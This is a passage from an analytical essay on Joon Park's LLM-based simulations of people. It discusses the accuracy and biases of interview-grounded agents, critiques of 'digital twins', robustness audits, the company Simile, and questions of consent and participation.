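Park traces the idea of simulation to his work on the report. He told Sequoia Capital that many colleagues were surprised at the time that the models could classify text or generate simple passages. He was less impressed, because designers had long known how to build interactions around such abilities. He was more interested in the fact that the models encoded human behaviour, and wondered what would happen if someone pushed that as far as possible. His recollection doesn't quite match the section, whose main example for communities was a classifier.

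He gave a second reason, from his background in social computing, the study of systems that people use together. Designers of social platforms had no good way to find out how a large crowd would behave except by releasing the product. Around the same time, Park was studying antisocial behaviour in online communities with Bernstein and Joseph Seering, so he would have had reason to want a way to test designs before release even if he had not worked on the report.

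In Latent Space's *Simulation*, another 2026 interview, Park described how he, Bernstein and Liang made the choice. They played what they called the time machine game, in which they imagined travelling ten years ahead and looking back for the one application that had mattered most. Their answer was to recreate the world. Park also recalled that they had considered storing the agents' memories as a network of linked facts or training a special model, but settled on plain text because language models already handled it well.

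These are recollections from about five years later by a founder of Simile, a company that sells simulations, and a founder may remember a more direct path than the one he took. Earlier evidence partly supports them. The citation in *Generative Agents* predates the company. In The Gradient Podcast's *Joon Park* (2023), the conversation also moves from the interaction section to social simulacra, although the episode's outline lists that transition as a "bad segue" by the host. So it is reasonable to believe that Park started thinking about simulation while working on the report, even though he and his co-authors did not include the idea in their section.

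The runner-up in the time machine game was a personal assistant that acts on its user's behalf. Park told Latent Space that simulation should come first, because an assistant needs a good model of the person it works for. His example was an assistant that orders a Hawaiian pizza for someone who doesn't like pineapple.

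## Do simulated people meet the cautions of 2021?

A simulated customer's mistakes are harder to notice than an assistant's wrong pizza order. A company that consults thousands of simulated customers may miss such mistakes unless somebody compares the simulations with real people, as Park's next study did. That study bears on three cautions from the interaction section: designers should learn people's values from the people themselves, models can have biases that their users don't notice, and patterns in past data don't show what causes what.

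### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults and compared the simulated answers with those the adults gave themselves. They have since rerun the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and revised the results.

An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours. It followed the script of an existing study, the American Voices Project, which asks people to tell the story of their life, and a language model chose the follow-up questions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. They gave the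 same answer to 79.5% of the survey questions, which is a reasonable benchmark for a simulation, since people are not perfectly consistent.

The researchers then prompted the model to answer as each participant, giving it different information each time. They left the question being predicted out of the input and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

| What the model received | Same answer as the person | As a share of retest agreement |
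|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the most common answer for everyone) | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics, such as age, race and politics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

The combined input closes 12.4 points, or about 65%, of the 19.1-point gap between demographics and retest agreement. Demographics alone did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer, so nearly all of the improvement came from what people had said about themselves.

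The interviews stated the answer to only about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions studying full-time probably has no supervisor at work. Much of the detail was unnecessary, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

The last column of the table explains an often-quoted figure. In the 2024 version, the interview-based simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants' own retest. This is a ratio, and the raw accuracy was just under 70%. On the same scale, giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% in the current version. Park stated the ratio correctly to Latent Space. He then contrasted 85% with the 50 to 60% that he said ordinary frontier models reach on the general population, but didn't say whether both figures used the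 same scale. If the lower figure is raw accuracy, the contrast greatly overstates the improvement.

The simulations start from people's own accounts, as the 2021 section called for, but they worked much better for attitudes than for choices with money at stake. These choices came from five games, including the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on demographics were off by 0.27 on average, and those based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 after two weeks. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show the values people express but not how they act on them when it costs them something.

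### Biases that are hard to see

A simulated answer can look plausible even when the whole set is skewed, so the researchers measured eight distortions that earlier work had found in simulated samples. The combined input reduced seven of them by 46 to 64% compared with demographics, but removed none of them.

Simulated people differ too little from each other. Their answers were 70% as spread out as real people's when the simulation used demographics, and 87% when it used the combined input. They are also too consistent politically. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among real people, 0.57 in the demographic simulation and 0.38 in the combined one. A designer who relied on these simulations would expect the public to be more sharply divided than it is.

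The eighth distortion did not shrink. In the games, the simulations leaned towards the choices that earn the most money, whatever the input.

The model also predicted some groups more accurately than others. With demographics as input, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the political groups it predicted best and worst. The combined input reduced this gap to 5.2 points, the same as the difference in how consistently those groups answered the retest. However, interviews alone widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points, and the combined input widened the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often. More information about individuals therefore doesn't guarantee equal accuracy across groups, so a designer would have to check each group separately.

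Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got worse results from a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used "digital twins", simulations of particular people based on their answers to more than 500 questions. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, then compared people and twins on 164 outcomes. The average correlation was about 0.20. Accuracy, measured by how close the answers were on each scale, was 74.8% for the twins, 74.6% for simulations that only had demographics, and 62.9% for random answers. The difference between the twins and the demographic simulations was not significant.

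Closeness and correlation measure different things. Suppose two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic simulation might answer 3 for both, while their twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the twins' answers show which person feels less in control. The extra 500 answers helped with correlation, raising it from about 0.15 to 0.20.

Park and colleagues used a newer model and interviews, which may explain part of the difference in results. But Peng and colleagues tried several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none got the correlation above 0.23. The subject matter is probably more important. The General Social Survey asks about work, family, religion and politics, which a person's life story and other survey answers also cover. The twins had to answer questions on topics that nobody had asked their originals about.

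Results from Verasight, a survey firm, fit this explanation. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that simulated respondents came within about two points of real polls on Donald Trump's approval and on the vote for Congress, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this result, but one would expect this pattern from models trained on past data.

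The twins also erred in a consistent direction. They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they represented, and found targeted advertising less intrusive. A company that asked them about its AI products could get approval that its customers would not give.

### Do the simulations get causes right?

An experiment is a better test of causal knowledge than a survey. In the five experiments, Park and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different versions of a situation. One tested whether people judge harm as worse when it looks intentional. They expressed each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the spread of the answers.

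The demographic simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. Interviews reduced this to 5.2, and interviews with surveys to 4.9. The remaining error could still ruin a study. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who trusted an effect inflated 4.9 times would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

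The simulations did better at ranking the experiments by the size of their effects, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects. In the one experiment that had no clear effect on people, the demographic simulation produced an effect, while the interview-based simulations did not. These are good signs, but five experiments are too few to show that the ranking would hold elsewhere.

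All five were also published studies, which the model's training data may have described. Peng and colleagues found direct signs of this problem when they tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep whatever option is already selected. Their twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment and none in a new version. The twins seem to have reproduced the published finding, which would be a case of the repetition of the past that the 2021 section warned about.

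*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit updated in September 2026, suggests that this risk is common. The researchers gave six recent models the instructions from 576 simulation studies and asked what each study was about. The models guessed correctly in 65.2% of cases. Older models guessed correctly in 50.8% of cases in an earlier pilot, but it covered only 39 papers, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

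Being able to guess a study's purpose when asked doesn't prove that the guess influenced the simulation. But the auditors also reran five studies with changes to the design, and in some of them the guess clearly mattered. One study tested the theory that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". In the original design, agents often named the theory in their reasoning, and 61% of the groups of three settled into the patterns it predicts. When agents had to work out from conversation who was friendly with whom, only 34% of the groups did.

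By contrast, the models rarely guessed what open-ended simulations like Smallville were for. But none of the ten such simulations in the audit used data from real societies as a reference.

Small changes in how a persona is presented can also affect how simulated people behave. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Every player had the same persona, someone strategic who wants the highest payoff, written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

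A researcher who used only GPT-5.2 and the paragraph would conclude that strategic people nearly always cooperate, but using the list instead would suggest that they rarely do. Someone who tested only DeepSeek could wrongly conclude that the layout doesn't matter.

These personas were short and generic, so the result doesn't show that agents built from a two-hour interview are equally fragile. Most cosmetic changes may also be harmless. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve open-weight models through five games. Changes that kept the information the same altered behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, but in one of those eight, swapping the order of two options reduced a model's cooperation by 58 points. Nobody can tell in advance which change will matter, so researchers have to test several versions before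 they attribute a result to human psychology.

### Individuals and groups

A simulation can be accurate about individuals without being accurate about the group, or the reverse. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would answer yes to a question. A simulation in which all 100 answer yes is right about 60 of them but shows a divided group as unanimous. Another might have exactly 60 people answer yes but pick the wrong ones, and be right about as few as 20 of the 100.

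The twins were weak in both respects. Their mean answer to a question was, on average, about as far from the real mean as a poll of ten people would typically be. Even a million twins would not reduce this error, because it comes from the model rather than the sample size.

Park and colleagues questioned their 1,052 simulations one by one, so the results don't show how those simulations would behave as a community. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes agents that did interact, by repeatedly choosing whether to cooperate with their neighbours in a network. Overall cooperation developed much as it does among people, but individual agents followed different rules from people in reacting to their neighbours. Because of this difference, such a simulation might stop matching human behaviour as soon as someone changed the situation.

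Interaction can also magnify an error. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the October follow-up to the prisoner's dilemma study, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that the layout of the persona changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by about 27 points on average against opponents with fixed strategies, and by 75 points when two copies played each other. With DeepSeek, interaction made the effect smaller. Bin Tareaf found that errors built up over time in a game where players pay into a shared fund. Eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do in the first round, but none did by the end.

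Park accepts that errors can accumulate, but told Sequoia Capital that their effect depends on the question. Some simulations converge, reaching much the same result despite small errors. His example was that networks of people always develop hubs, a few members with far more connections than the rest. Other simulations, such as those of an election, diverge, so he would run them 100 times and count how often each result occurs.

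One of the five studies that *The PIMMUR Principles* reran is consistent with Park's example. Networks with a few very popular members formed both when agents saw how many friends everyone had and when they only got to know each other by talking. But he also said there is no reliable way yet to tell in advance which questions converge. Running a simulation 100 times doesn't solve this, because if the model is biased, all 100 runs share the bias.

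### From research to Simile

In the 2023 paper on generative agents, Park and his co-authors wrote that the agents should "never be a substitute for real human input" in studies and design. They recommended using them for early prototypes, or for tests that would be difficult or risky with real people. Park now runs Simile, whose customers use simulations to make business decisions. *The Human Layer of AI*, by Simile's investor Bain Capital Ventures, also lists Bernstein, Liang and Lainie Yallen on the founding team. Yallen came from the business side of several technology companies. Simile raised $100 million in February 2026, according to its law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), and Index Ventures' *Simulating Society at Scale* announced another $200 million later that year.

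Simile's customers include the pharmacy chain CVS. Many start by testing product ideas or marketing messages. Park told Sequoia Capital that companies usually test five to ten ideas at most, and could test 1,000 in simulation. For each customer, Simile recruits real people from the population of interest, collects data from them with their consent, and builds agents that the customer can question about other subjects.

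Park thinks ordinary language models have learned mainly from what people write online, which differs from what they do. AI companies also train these models to be rational, while a good simulation has to make the same mistakes as the person it simulates. He gave the example of his own trip home from Stanford. A model would have called him a car or looked up a bus, but he liked to walk the 40 minutes because it helped him think.

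Simile therefore combines three kinds of data. Interviews supply unusual details about people's lives. Records of purchases and other behaviour show what people actually do. Randomised trials, which Park considers perhaps the most important, show what changes their behaviour. Simile runs its own trials and gives participants' choices real consequences, for example by sending them the items they choose in an online shop.

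This answers the 2021 caution about causes more directly than anything in his earlier work, because a randomised trial is designed to separate causes from correlations. It also addresses the failure in the economic games, where interviews and surveys were not enough. It is harder to judge whether it works, because the published evidence Park cited comes from a different model than the one Simile sells. He told Latent Space that training that model on trials from an open research archive significantly improved its predictions of behaviour.

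He also argues that simulation is different from prediction. A manager who hears that sales will collapse in two quarters can't do much with the forecast, and wants to know what to do now to avoid it. A simulation can show where different actions might lead, including side effects nobody asked about. For example, a campaign for an electric car might change how people see the maker's other cars and reduce total sales.

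The distinction is useful when a simulation only suggests possibilities for people to investigate. But a simulation used to recommend one option over another has to predict what would happen under each, including the options nobody takes. Those predictions are harder to make, and there is less evidence to check them against. Ye and colleagues ask for modest evidence when a simulation generates hypotheses and for the strongest evidence when it evaluates a policy. Bin Tareaf concluded that current simulations, at least with the open-weight models he tested, support only exploratory claims.

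Park has named a threshold for decisions. Simile compares the distributions of simulated and real answers, and he regards a distance below 0.15 as quite strong evidence. Below that distance, fewer than 15 in 100 answers would have to change for the two to match. That may be good enough for a question with several options, but on a yes-or-no question, a simulation could show 60% support for something that 46% of people want and still meet the threshold.

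Simile's business is hard to reconcile with the rule of 2023. Park told Latent Space that much of the demand comes from places where companies have used human panels, which "we can now replace with agents". He then said that this was not replacing human panels, because the agents are grounded in real people. Both statements can be true if Simile keeps collecting data from people while its customers ask them less, but then the agents still replace human input for the particular decision, which is what the rule was about. Park was more cautious in the revised study, which he wrote with Bernstein, Liang and others after they had founded the company. They wrote that the findings don't establish that simulated observations "can, or should, replace human observations".

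### Does being simulated count as taking part?

Park's strongest argument is that simulation can include people whom nobody consults. He told Latent Space that it can ensure that their voices are "represented in rooms" where others make decisions for them. Real consultation is slow and expensive, even for organisations that say they listen to their users, and no one would answer 1,000 questions for one company. If the alternative is a manager's guess, an imperfect simulation based on interviews could well serve people better.

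But being represented this way is much less than taking part. The people Simile interviews agree to share their data, but they can't know every question their agents will answer. Most people in the population the agents represent haven't agreed to anything. Ordinary surveys are also used to draw conclusions about people who never took them, and they give respondents little power over the result. Survey respondents at least see the actual question, though, and can refuse it or answer in a way that earlier data wouldn't suggest.

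The interaction section had recommended participatory design, which gives participants more say than a survey does because they can reject all the options or propose another. A simulation might predict how a community would vote on the rule for its comment filter, but the members would not have discussed the rule or agreed to it, so they would have less reason to accept the filter's decisions.

Polling organisations set similar limits. Pew Research Center has studied AI respondents but doesn't use them in its reporting, because it considers asking real people a core point of polling, however accurate the imitations become. Gallup, Simile's partner, sees a use for simulated responses in testing questionnaires and refining hypotheses before researchers survey real people, and promises never to present simulated responses as human.

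Used like this, simulation can improve participation, because a team that has already found the confusing questions and obvious flaws wastes less of people's time. Replacing real people with simulations would do the most harm in politics. Park said that Simile had not yet worked deeply in that area and wanted safeguards first. Even accurate simulations would be a problem there, because a government that ignores real people has to face their complaints, but it can ignore a simulated objection without anyone outside learning of it.
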